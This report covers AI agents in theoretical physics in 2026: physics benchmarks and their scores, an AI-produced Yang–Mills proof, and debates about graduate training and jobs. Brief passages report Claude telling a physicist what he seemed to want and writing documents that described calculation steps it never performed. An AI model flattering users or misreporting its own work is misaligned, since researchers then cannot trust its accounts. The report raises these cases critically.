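In the spring of 2026, while arXiv was tightening its rules, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru gave a leading AI model a physics problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but came closer than he had expected. He and a colleague decided to build a benchmark out of such problems. By the time they finished it in October, the best model could solve nearly all of the problems.

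### Fifty problems that were not online

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wanted to rule out memorised answers, so for *TheoPhysEval* they asked physicists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Thirty-two physicists, including Raju, supplied 50 problems on subjects from fluid flow and bacteria to black holes. Some problems came from the physicists' private notes, but more often they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the original answer no longer helped. Raju wrote on his blog, as quoted by Kagan-Kans, that contributors had to "sacrifice potential publication elsewhere, or else undertake a small research project".

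Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day without AI, and that a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. None of the problems is a famous open question, because the organisers told contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it.

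One of the simplest problems is a game in which two players sit in different holes out of three, and neither knows which hole the other is in. They take turns bombing a hole, and the first to hit the other wins. Players can bomb their own hole without being hurt, and both remember every strike. The task is to find each player's best strategy and chance of winning.

Suppose the first player always bombs one of the other two holes. This first strike hits half the time. After a miss, the second player knows that the first player is in neither the bombed hole nor the second player's own, and wins with the next strike. Each player therefore wins half the time.

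The first player can do better by sometimes bombing their own hole as a bluff. If the probability of a bluff is p, a hit and a miss each have probability (1 − p)/2. A second player who survives the first strike must decide whether it was a bluff or a miss. With p = 1/3 the two are equally likely, so the second player can only guess. A wrong guess loses, because the first player either already knew where the second was or can now work it out. The first player therefore wins 2/3 of games, 1/3 at once and 1/3 after a wrong guess. The second player can limit the first player's chance of winning to 2/3 by bombing the hole the first player bombed 1/3 of the time and the remaining hole 2/3 of the time.

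All five AI agents in the study solved this problem. A harder one was to find the Page time of a black string, an elongated black hole. The Page time is when the entropy of the black string's radiation stops growing. Theorists calculate that entropy from the area of a surface. One candidate surface passes through the horizon, and its area grows with time. Another has a constant area, and the Page time is when the two areas are equal. Raju, Andreas Karch and others had published the calculation for five spacetime dimensions in 2020, but this problem is set in four. The four-dimensional equations have no exact solution and are hard to handle numerically at both ends of the range, so a solver needs numerical skill as well as knowledge of black holes. Raju took about a day to adapt his own work. Two agents got the right answer, and two of the others used formulas that hold only in five dimensions.

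### Grading and scores

The same formula can be written in many ways, which makes automatic grading difficult. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by turning formulas into numbers. For example, one contributor asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values for the axion's mass and speed and the material's properties, then compared the agent's number with the contributor's.

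Each agent got a single prompt and no hints. It could write and run programs, and it attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per correct answer, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $2.79 |
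| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $14.84 |

Each cost is the total at standard prices divided by the number of correct answers. The researchers paid less for GLM because they had a subscription. GLM scored better without the web mostly because a sign error near the start of one run spoiled its answers to four linked problems. The other agents solved at most three fewer problems without web search, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature.

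The best score rose twice before publication. In September, Raju told a colloquium that the leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. Astra then solved nearly 90% of the finished set. According to Kagan-Kans, the researchers showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The contributors found and corrected subtle errors in several of their answers, which raised Astra's score to 49.

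Tabarrok (2026) named his blog post, *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, after this disagreement. In December 2025, by contrast, Claude tended to give Schwartz the answer he seemed to want. The correction slightly favours Astra, since the researchers had no reason to recheck answers on which it and a contributor agreed. But two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number to several digits.

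There are other reasons for caution. Some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked to a developer. With only 50 problems, Astra's real success rate could be somewhat lower than 98%, since a model with a true rate of 90% would get at least 49 right about 3% of the time. Nobody gave the test to people, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it.

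The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that produces a plotted curve, using at most five terms and no derivative above the first. The intended equation contains derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, which mathematicians can define but few physicists use, and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues admit that this plays on the words "differential equation", but they kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to relax their assumptions to explain messy data. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the numbers.

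Raju doesn't plan a second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans.

His result was surprising partly because older benchmarks had made the models look much weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32% on CritPt, a set of about 70 research-level problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Sous and colleagues had experts review such tests and found that faults in the questions, reference solutions or grading explained most of the answers marked wrong. Only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong contained real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

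The corrected CritPt score, on the 54 problems that the experts kept, was 94.4%. This score counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, so a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score about 94%. The correction for the physics questions in another test, Humanity's Last Exam, is easier to interpret because it uses the average over four attempts, which rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

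### How theorists were working by autumn

Leading theorists were already using these models in their research. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena of the Institute for Advanced Study acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two 2026 papers, and told Kagan-Kans that physicists increasingly find AI useful for "calculations that in the past were maybe too long".

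Karch, who works at the University of Texas at Austin, runs agents around the clock on a free subscription from OpenAI. He had written one of the wrong answers in Raju's benchmark. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it has produced criticism of nearly all of them. Models usually produce criticism when asked for it, so this doesn't mean that nearly all the papers contain serious errors.

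Schwartz had gone furthest. In an October interview, he counted 20 sessions open on his computer, each on a different problem and each with 10 to 20 agents, according to Steed's (2026) article for the Chinese science outlet Guokr, which draws on Kagan-Kans's interviews. That makes 200 to 400 agents. Seven months earlier, he had described moving between four or five projects. He can't be checking each agent as closely as he checked Claude in December. Anthropic pays for at least some of this. It had asked what he would do with more tokens, and gave them to him when he said he would have to try it to find out.

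The same speed has made some physicists more secretive. Karch said that anyone who hears a good idea can now set an agent to work on it immediately, so people with big ideas keep them to themselves.

Another physicist, Emre Onur Kahya, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. This is weaker evidence than Raju's test, because the model may have learned from the published thesis or papers based on it.

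AI has also helped with problems that had resisted experts for years. *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* (Dumé, 2026), published by Physics World in August, describes one such case. The laureate is probably Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 prize. In June, he and Francesco Zamponi had posted a proof that Chandra and colleagues cite as an example of experts using AI agents. The proof concerns jamming, the point at which a loose collection of grains packs tightly enough to become rigid. Near that point, quantities such as the gaps between grains follow power laws, and the proof establishes an exact relation between the exponents. Physicists can test such a relation numerically long before anyone proves it, which makes it a clear target.

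The faster collider calculations that Wehlen reported in November had an even clearer target. Simulating collisions at the LHC means calculating scattering amplitudes for a huge number of possible outcomes, so a more efficient method saves a lot of computing time. A language model can propose an algorithm, and an ordinary program can then check that it gives the same amplitudes as the old one and time how long it takes. Agents can therefore try many ideas without a physicist judging each one.

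### The Yang–Mills proof

The most prominent result of the autumn was a theorem about Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory that physicists now use for the strong force. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed it in 1954. The pure version describes gluons without quarks. Physicists had calculated with its quantum form for decades, but nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions.

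A prediction is an average over every possible configuration of the gluon field. In the form that mathematicians prefer, which treats time like another direction of space, each configuration has the weight e^(−S), where S, called the action, is larger for fields that vary more. The difficulty is that spacetime contains infinitely many points, so the average isn't an ordinary integral.

Physicists usually avoid this problem by replacing a region of spacetime with a grid of spacing *a*. The average is then an ordinary integral over finitely many variables. They then reduce *a* in steps, adjusting the strength of the force each time to keep a chosen physical quantity fixed. Computer simulations suggest that the other predictions also approach fixed values. One way to prove existence would be to show that the predictions always do this as *a* shrinks to zero and the region grows to infinity,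 and that the limit obeys both relativity and quantum mechanics.

On 26 October OpenAI released a 1,147-page proof by one of its models, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof and accepted it in November. David Gross, who led the committee, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances, a property of this theory. The committee was useful even though a computer had checked the logic, because people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what physicists mean by the theory. Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics went wrong at this kind of step when it used a condition that tested for the wrong property.

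In the committee's paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also complained that the earlier human work on which the proof rests had not received proper credit. This problem could become common, since a model that has memorised a method can use it without looking up the paper it came from.

Proving existence is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. That half was still open in late November, and on 4 December Ren Pingsheng (2026) still described the problem as half solved in an article for the Chinese outlet Fanpu. Gluons have no mass, but they seem to exist only in bound clumps called glueballs, and in simulations the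 lightest glueball has roughly 1.7 times the mass of a proton. A mass gap Δ would make the influence of one point on another fall off with distance r like e^(−Δr), in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant are 1. This would help explain why the strong force has such a short range.

Physicists responded coolly to the existence proof. Most had long assumed that the theory was consistent, and the proof doesn't change any prediction they compare with experiments. According to Steed, Karch said on social media that the proof tidied things up for the mathematically fastidious and that no physicist cared. This remark understates the proof's value as mathematics. Earlier in October, before the proof came out, Chandra and colleagues had written that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In December, Ren still saw no major AI-led discovery in physics,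 although Anthropic had by then announced that Claude had solved an open problem about black holes.

### Problems without an answer key

In each of Raju's fifty problems, somebody has already decided what to calculate. If a calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues find that agents are not good at changing direction like this, and that when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions from their own work and that they can't quantify them.

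*FrontierPhysics* (2026) measures more of the research process. Forty-two physicists created 56 tasks from their own research in theory, computation and experiment. An agent has to review the literature, make a plan, carry it out and write a paper. It passes only if its results pass automatic tests and the work meets essential standards set by the experts. The best result among 22 models in 26 set-ups was 46 passes in 168 attempts (27%). The researchers read through the agents' work and found that the main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition. Missing knowledge and errors in execution mattered less.

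Open-endedness explains only part of the gap between 98% and 27%. The tasks in *FrontierPhysics* are also longer, and an agent can fail them for several reasons, compared with one in Raju's test. If a project needs ten steps and an agent gets each right 90% of the time, it completes only 35% of such projects without an error. Faults in the tasks could also have lowered the scores, as they did in the older benchmarks, though reading the agents' work should have exposed many of these faults.

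In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) gives two historical examples of this intuition. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain why electrons in a thin layer, in a strong magnetic field, behave as if they carried fractions of an electron's charge. Nobody could solve the equations for so many interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed a solution with the right symmetry. He later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

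The other example is a method that Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher invented for phase transitions. As a magnet approaches the temperature T_c at which it loses its magnetism, the distance over which its atoms influence one another grows like 1/|T − T_c|^ν. The exponent ν is very hard to calculate in three dimensions, but in four it is simply 1/2. Wilson and Fisher treated the number of dimensions as 4 − ε and expanded the answer for small ε. For the simplest kind of magnet, the series begins

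ν = 1/2 + ε/12 + 7ε²/162 + …

In three dimensions, ε = 1, which isn't small, so the first few terms aren't guaranteed to be accurate. They nevertheless give 0.627, close to the accepted value of 0.630. A current model could presumably work out these terms, and the problem would fit well into Raju's benchmark. But the calculation became a well-defined problem only after somebody thought of varying the number of dimensions.

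*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a more direct test in computing, where projects are quicker than in physics. An agent received the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and the people who had written each paper graded the agent's work on it. The conclusion is the title of the accompanying post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two cases are only early evidence, but they agree with what Chandra and colleagues report from physics.

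The usual explanation for AI's slower progress in physics is a lack of feedback. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a project to build an autonomous agent for theoretical physics, says the subject is hard for agents because much of it can't be tested by experiment at first and is too informal for the proof-checking software that mathematicians use. Raju's results show that agents can manage without such feedback when the problem is well posed, but their training still depends on it. Scott Aaronson, the quantum computing theorist, told Kagan-Kans that AI conquered mathematics and programming first because feedback is available there. Some physicists he knows think physics is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics.

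### Quantum gravity and the need for measurements

A theory of quantum gravity may take longer than that. It would combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, which contradict each other in places such as the inside of a black hole. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that no machine can certify that a proposal is the correct theory, because it isn't even clear what the rules are.

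Experiments can't settle the question either. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the LHC. If a collider's radius had to grow in proportion, it would be some 450 light years, compared with the LHC's 4.3 kilometres. The leading candidate, string theory, also permits 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes by a common estimate, and nobody knows whether ours is one of them. Karch says physicists lack experiments, not ideas. If so, AI could help most by finding a test that current instruments can perform, or by proving that most of the candidates are internally inconsistent.

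On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford University posted a new approach to quantum gravity. He said that several of its calculations and proofs came from months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens, eleven times as many as Schwartz's C-parameter project. Some people on social media claimed that AI had discovered the unified theory of physics. Specialists can check the mathematics, but no foreseeable experiment can test whether the approach describes nature.

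Other questions need measurements that physicists do know how to make, and there AI can help in a more limited way. *AI's black box problem*, by Malone, cites a review of the measurements that led to and followed the discovery of the Higgs boson, which found that reaching the same sensitivity without machine learning would have taken 15 to 125% more data. Machine learning can thus save years of running an accelerator, but it can't extract a signal that the data don't contain. Malone also describes a program ATLAS used that learns what ordinary collisions look like and flags unusual ones, so physicists needn't know in advance what they are looking for. A search with this method, published in 2024, found no significant deviation from the standard theory.

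Measurement is faster where robots can do it. Malone reports that an automated laboratory called A-Lab carried out 355 experiments in 17 days in 2023 and made 41 new materials. Other chemists later argued that the system had analyzed its measurements incorrectly and that none of the materials was new. So even an experiment that takes an hour may need a careful person to interpret it. Other measurements remain slow because they need new equipment, such as a particle detector that takes decades to plan and build.

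### Answers that people can't follow

Malone's main concern is that AI may produce correct results that physicists don't understand. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, told her he cares more about reproducing a result than about interpreting it. Particle physicists already trust their sorting programs because the results can be reproduced. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel thinks the same could apply to a fully autonomous AI scientist, since people could repeat its calculations and test its predictions.

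Greljo's answer works for an amplitude or a particle's mass. It is less satisfying for a long proof, which people may be able to confirm only by running another program. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic produced with Claude in November, runs to about 17 million lines of code, according to Steed. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. A reader could be certain that the theorem is true without learning why, and knowing why often leads to the next idea. The problem could be worse in quantum gravity, because physicists would have to judge an untestable theory by its reasoning, which is hard if nobody can follow it.

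Presentation may be part of the obstacle. Nichol Furey, a mathematical physicist at Humboldt University of Berlin, told Malone that people in her field often write too opaquely, while AI systems write with their readers in mind. A model that can find a proof might also be able to explain it, and a physicist can keep asking questions until the explanation makes sense. But a clear explanation may not match the work behind it. Claude's documents for Schwartz looked convincing even when they described steps that Claude had never carried out.

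In October, Schwartz forecast that AI would write papers on its own by summer 2027, and that a year later people would no longer understand what it was doing. Kagan-Kans asked several physicists whether they would accept a theory of quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics as a human activity, and Steed relays their answers. Schwartz joked that this was selling one's soul to the devil, and said he would do it. Maldacena doesn't mind who creates the knowledge as long as people can still understand it. Harlow would refuse, and said he probably wouldn't even look at the result and would find a bar where he could play the piano.

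## By December 2026: students, jobs and the society's policy

The early-career physicists in Denver wanted advice about their careers. Schwartz and Ginsberg agreed that people should get good at asking the right questions. An attendee who described the session in APS FIAP's *Spring 2026 Newsletter* (2026), a bulletin for industrial physicists, didn't see how young physicists could follow that advice. Until now, they have usually developed this skill "by grinding through calculations and problems", and AI is taking over that work.

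### How physicists learn to check

The problem has five steps:

1. A beginner does routine calculations and gets many of them wrong.
2. Finding the mistakes teaches the beginner what a right answer looks like and which checks expose a wrong one.
3. An AI agent can now do the calculations, so a beginner can finish a project without making those mistakes or finding them.
4. The agent makes mistakes too, and it takes someone with that experience to find them.
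5. As today's supervisors retire, fewer people will have the experience.

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, the Berkeley cosmologist Karamanis compares two invented doctoral students. Each gets a problem that would take their supervisor a month or two and a beginner about a year. Alice works through hers herself. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, fix his code and write the text. Their weekly reports are similar, and each publishes one sound paper. But only Alice can now look at a plot and suspect that something is wrong before checking.

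Karamanis argues that Schwartz questioned Claude's ln 3 term because he had spent years working out similar terms by hand. If Bob had been the supervisor, Karamanis says, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known. Schwartz partly agrees, calling such grunt work "one of the main mechanisms by which grad students learn", though he was relieved to hand it over.

The fifth step would take decades. If a career lasts 35 years and physicists retire at a steady rate, the profession would still have 71% of its experienced checkers ten years after it stopped training new ones. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics, gave a similar timescale when he told Sokol that science could disappear in 50 years "because nobody will know how to do anything". The argument therefore matters for the profession mainly if models still need expert checking in the 2040s, but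 Schwartz expects AI to outperform people in every domain by about 2036.

Karamanis has heard since 2023 that he should "just wait" for better models. He replies that better models only widen the range of problems a supervised agent can tackle, and that the supervisor still has to know what the answer should look like. His reply has become weaker for well-defined problems since GPT-6 Astra found errors in physicists' own solutions, but it is still persuasive for open-ended research, which agents do much less well.

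4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026), a post on a physics blog, gives two other reasons to keep training people. Physicists rarely write down the thinking behind their work, so models have little of it to learn from. A model also starts each session with nothing from its earlier experience except any notes, while a scientist can draw on a whole career. The blogger calls these arguments suggestive and admits to having no conclusive ones.

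The same post addresses the objection that today's students do fine without calculating certain numbers digit by digit by hand, as Leonhard Euler did in the 1700s. The blogger replies that programming a computer teaches some of the same skills, such as saying exactly what you mean and noticing what follows from the details. Using a language model well also takes those skills, but it teaches them badly because the model's response to an instruction isn't predictable.

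Physicists have dropped skills before. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, Sarah Demers of Yale recalls that some American doctoral programmes once required students to read German because important papers were written in it. She doesn't claim to know which of today's skills physicists will drop.

In Demers's best case, AI spares students the tedious part of their training. A new undergraduate in her group might once have spent five months getting to a first meaningful plot, and AI could make that much faster. Students could then start working out sooner which questions are interesting and how to answer them. AI also makes it easier to revive data from old experiments whose software no longer runs, which could give beginners more to work on.

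She is much more wary of inexperienced people using a chatbot as a "thought partner". Some of her senior colleagues find it productive to use one this way, but she says a user has to know enough to notice when the conversation is going "off the rails". She also values the conversations with people that a chatbot replaces. As a graduate student, before she could search for answers online, she often had to admit to somebody that she didn't understand something. She found it humiliating, but she learned a lot from those conversations.

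Demers would gladly spare students the work of dealing with buggy code and awkward data formats, but Karamanis thinks nobody can tell in advance which afternoon of debugging will teach something important. She is probably right about data formats, which have little to do with physics. He has a better case when the bug is a wrong sign or a missing factor of two, since Schwartz had to catch such errors in Claude's work.

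The evidence for either view is mostly personal experience, much of it from people who trained before these tools existed. One physicist who has worked in several fields commented on Natelson's *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* that it took over ten years to start making solid contributions across them, and that AI could have sped this up significantly. That may be true, but the commenter had already learned to recognise a good question.

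A small survey of gravity theorists also suggests that experienced physicists are comfortable with AI. Guzmán Monsalve and Karamitsos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and LLMs in theoretical physics research*, asked 48 people to rate their reliance on it from 1 to 5. (The slides are dated July 2025 but mention events from June 2026.) None of the seven faculty members answered 1 or 2, while postdocs were split between heavy and light users. The survey is too small to show a trend and didn't measure what anyone had learned. To measure learning, researchers would have to follow students like Alice and Bob for years.

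### What a doctorate is for

If an agent can do a student's project, a supervisor needs another reason to take on the student. Martínez-Galarza, the deputy head of Garraffo's AI group, told Sokol that he could turn many of the things he discusses with students into a prompt and get results much faster, though he hadn't wanted to say so in front of them. "But do I want that?" he asked.

Natelson answers that university research is also "about educating people". More than 20 physicists reached a similar view at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara on 11 December 2025, shortly before Schwartz began his calculation. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) summarises their discussion. All the participants use AI in their research, but they thought students should sometimes do by hand what a machine could do, because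 a doctorate exists to help the student understand physics. They also recognised that some students feel threatened and see little point in retracing what AI already "understands".

This is a good reason to want a doctorate but not necessarily a reason for anyone else to pay for one. The Kavli group called a student's salary part of a social contract. It also argued, more practically, that a physics doctorate teaches people to model many kinds of complex systems, which is useful outside physics, and that AI companies hire many physicists. That argument depends on demand for such people, but AI companies are also trying to automate research.

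The participants also rejected claims that AI will "solve" physics in some number of years. They argued that physics keeps producing new predictions to test, and that progress mostly depends on building and running large experiments. They worried that researchers and students without access to the best models would fall behind. One suggestion was separate journals for human-reviewed and AI-reviewed work.

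Michael Brenner of Harvard predicted at the university's panel in April, Pattison reports, that students would no longer earn a doctorate for a boring project that AI can do faster, and would have to take on questions that matter. But if Karamanis is right, students learn to tackle such questions by doing boring projects first.

Departments could keep such projects as exercises and stop expecting a publishable result. Textbook problems already work this way. Dashun Wang of Northwestern University called AI "airplanes for the mind" at a panel in Denver, according to APS News, and pilots do part of their training in simulators rather than on real flights. But hiring committees count papers, so a student who spends a year on an exercise could lose a job to one who published three papers with an AI agent.

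### Advice for someone starting now

Schwartz first advises students to take language models seriously and find out what the models do well and where they fail. He warns students not to just wait for the next version after they catch a model making something up.

He also suggests experimental science, especially hands-on work. Claude cannot compute what is in a human cell or whether the San Andreas fault is growing, because somebody has to measure these things. Much of experimental physics consists of jobs like reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a steel flange by feel. A robot hand that could do this safely would be very hard and expensive to build.

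This is sensible, but it protects some tasks better than careers. Schwartz expects AI to be "bossing us around" in the laboratory. A person who tightens flanges on an agent's instructions is doing a technician's job and may not need a doctorate for it. Experiments also depend on expensive equipment, so students who choose experimental work are more exposed to budget cuts than those who choose theory.

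Schwartz imagines that in about ten years theoretical physics could become like music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way. Natelson took this to mean that theory would become "a specialist hobby" and wasn't ready to believe it would happen soon. Schwartz's comparison is a little less bleak, since universities employ people to teach music theory and French literature. But physics departments also depend on research grants, and few governments would pay as much for a subject whose discoveries came from machines.

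A student who applies now will start in autumn 2027 and, after a typical six-year doctorate, graduate in about 2033. Nobody knows whether experts will still need to check AI's work by then, so it helps to compare the options in both cases.

| Choice | If AI still needs expert checking in 2033 | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to calculate first, then delegate | Has a skill that may be scarce | Understands the physics but may have no advantage at work |
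| Delegate from the start | Has more papers but can't find the errors in them | Loses little at work but understands less |
| Choose hands-on experiment | Has skills that laboratories need | Probably still has work, perhaps under AI's direction |

A young physicist should therefore learn to do the basic calculations of the field unaided and then learn the tools thoroughly. The main drawback is fewer papers in the first few years. Karamanis's research group offers a useful standard for when to delegate. Its members use agents regularly, but they know what the code should do before they ask for it and can explain every function, parameter and modelling choice afterwards.

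This advice also works for someone who later leaves academia, as Karamanis says most doctoral students do within a few years of finishing. It doesn't guarantee a job. In Sokol's article, an anonymous physics graduate student complained that Schwartz's essay "implies that everyone sitting in that office is obsolete" until their third year. The student doubted that AI could replace them so easily, but also used language models and said others were trying to be realistic about their careers.

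### Admissions and jobs

American physics departments are already admitting fewer graduate students, but the evidence points to funding and visas as the cause. *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions in Physics* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026) reports that the number of first-year graduate students in doctorate-granting departments fell by 270, or 8%, in autumn 2025. Apart from the pandemic year of 2020, this was the largest fall since 1994. International students accounted for 171 of the 270, although they had been less than half of the previous year's intake.

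The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause. American programmes generally want an answer from applicants by 15 April, so most of these students had decided by spring 2025, several months before Schwartz says GPT-5 could do graduate coursework. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which collects statistics on the profession, reported in *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) that more than half of the programmes that planned a smaller intake gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason.

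The next group of students applied after the models had improved, so AI could have affected their choices. In the Physics Today article *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, Feder (2026) gives an early estimate that enrolment fell a further 13–18% in autumn 2026. Together, the two declines would leave enrolment 20–25% below its 2024 level. Feder attributes both declines mostly to fewer international students.

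In spring 2026, Mulvey and Owens surveyed the heads of physics and astronomy departments and based their admissions figures on 81 that grant doctorates. More than 60% reported fewer international applications than the year before, and 55% had made fewer offers to international students. Applications from American students hardly changed in about half the departments, and elsewhere rose about as often as they fell. If fear of AI were putting people off physics, it should have put off Americans too. (A poor job market could hide part of such an effect by sending more graduates back to university.)

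The chairs' comments were about visas, budgets and foreign applicants losing interest in the United States. One chair expected a 10% cut to the teaching budget, which would shrink the graduate programme by about 10%. Mulvey and Owens don't list AI among the main themes, but none of the questions they published was about it.

Figures for all subjects show the same split. The AAU, an association of research universities, found that applications to doctoral programmes rose by 3% among domestic students and fell by 21% among international ones. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* reports that international applicants who turned down places cited visas and costs.

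Doubts about research careers also began early. Feder describes a survey in which the economists Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur asked 916 young scientists in spring 2025 how they felt then and how they had felt six months earlier.

| | Six months earlier | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Satisfied with having pursued a doctorate | 92% | 76% |

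All of them were biomedical scientists, whose field depends more on the National Institutes of Health than physics does, and they may not have remembered their earlier feelings accurately. But the physics figures are similar in one respect, with 29% of the non-citizens who earned physics doctorates in 2024–25 leaving the country, up from 16% the year before. Among citizens, the share rose from 9% to 12%.

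None of these figures shows how AI is affecting physics jobs. Finding out would require comparing hiring between theory and experiment, or between groups that use agents heavily and groups that don't, while allowing for budget cuts. Asking supervisors whether they would replace a departing student if they had the money would also help.

AI may itself affect funding for physics. One theorist in the survey by Guzmán Monsalve and Karamitsos asked why politicians would pay for scientists and universities if they believed knowledge would "emerge magically from an AI". On this view, physicists could lose their jobs because of AI even if it can't do their work.

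### The Genesis Mission

The United States government is also spending heavily on AI for science. In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. APS's *AI Town Hall*, the programme entry for the Denver meeting, lists Hal Finkel of the department's Office of Science as the speaker on the mission. Jonathan Bagger of the APS introduced the meeting, and the other two speakers were Rachel Burley, on the society's journals, and Demers, on its planned policy statement. The society also wanted to hear about members' experiences with AI.

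The Department of Energy selected 278 Genesis Mission projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection didn't guarantee funding, because the department could still cancel an award during negotiations. The White House put total federal commitments at $5 billion, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to nuclear energy.

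One of the projects involves Demers's own experiment, Mu2e at Fermilab near Chicago, which will look for muons turning into electrons. The physicists can adjust the strength of the magnetic fields, the position of the target and much else. An AI system will help them find good combinations of these settings, help that Demers calls "a godsend".

The Department of Energy raised the number of projects to 297 in October by adding 12 larger awards worth $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will use AI to speed up supercomputer calculations of the strong force. Another, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is meant to design and run particle accelerators.

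The same day, the department announced a pilot scheme for about 100 doctoral students, who would train in both AI and another science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes a four-year doctorate with one placement at a national laboratory or research facility and another in industry. The planned budget is up to $100 million, or up to $1 million per student, including setting up the programmes. Of that, $20 million is for the first year, and the rest depends on Congress.

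The Department of Energy says the country must train 100,000 scientists and engineers in AI-powered science over ten years, so the pilot covers a thousandth of that number. The pilot is also for domestic students, while most of the fall in physics enrolment is among international students. Students would finish in four years instead of six and complete two placements, which would leave less time for the slow learning that Karamanis thinks matters most. But they would work with instruments and data, as Schwartz recommends.

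Critics fear that the money for Genesis comes out of other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. If the reports are right, some students could lose their places because their funding went to AI, even if AI can't do their work.

Most of the changes that physics departments described to Mulvey and Owens were also about money, such as smaller intakes and fewer teaching assistantships. Most departments expected to make about as many offers for autumn 2027 as for 2026, which would keep offers to international students at their reduced level. Changes to what students learn are harder to find. Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, says physicists haven't yet worked out which skills their students will need.

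### The society's statement on AI

Demers is leading work on an APS policy statement about AI, which Quanta expects around spring 2027. She has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. She objects partly because developers trained the models on other people's writing, probably including hers, and the models don't credit it properly. She and Emily Coates, a former New York City Ballet dancer, wrote a book on physics and dance. A reader with a question about the subject can now get Demers and Coates's ideas from a chatbot instead of asking them, so the two lose a conversation they might have learned from.

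She also has a scientific reason for insisting on credit. Physicists judge an idea partly by tracing where it came from and who has tested it, and she fears that without attribution they will "lose track of what's valid". The experts who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof later made a similar complaint about missing credit. Yet she understands the excitement, and told Quanta, "It's so wrong, and it's so incredible, simultaneously."

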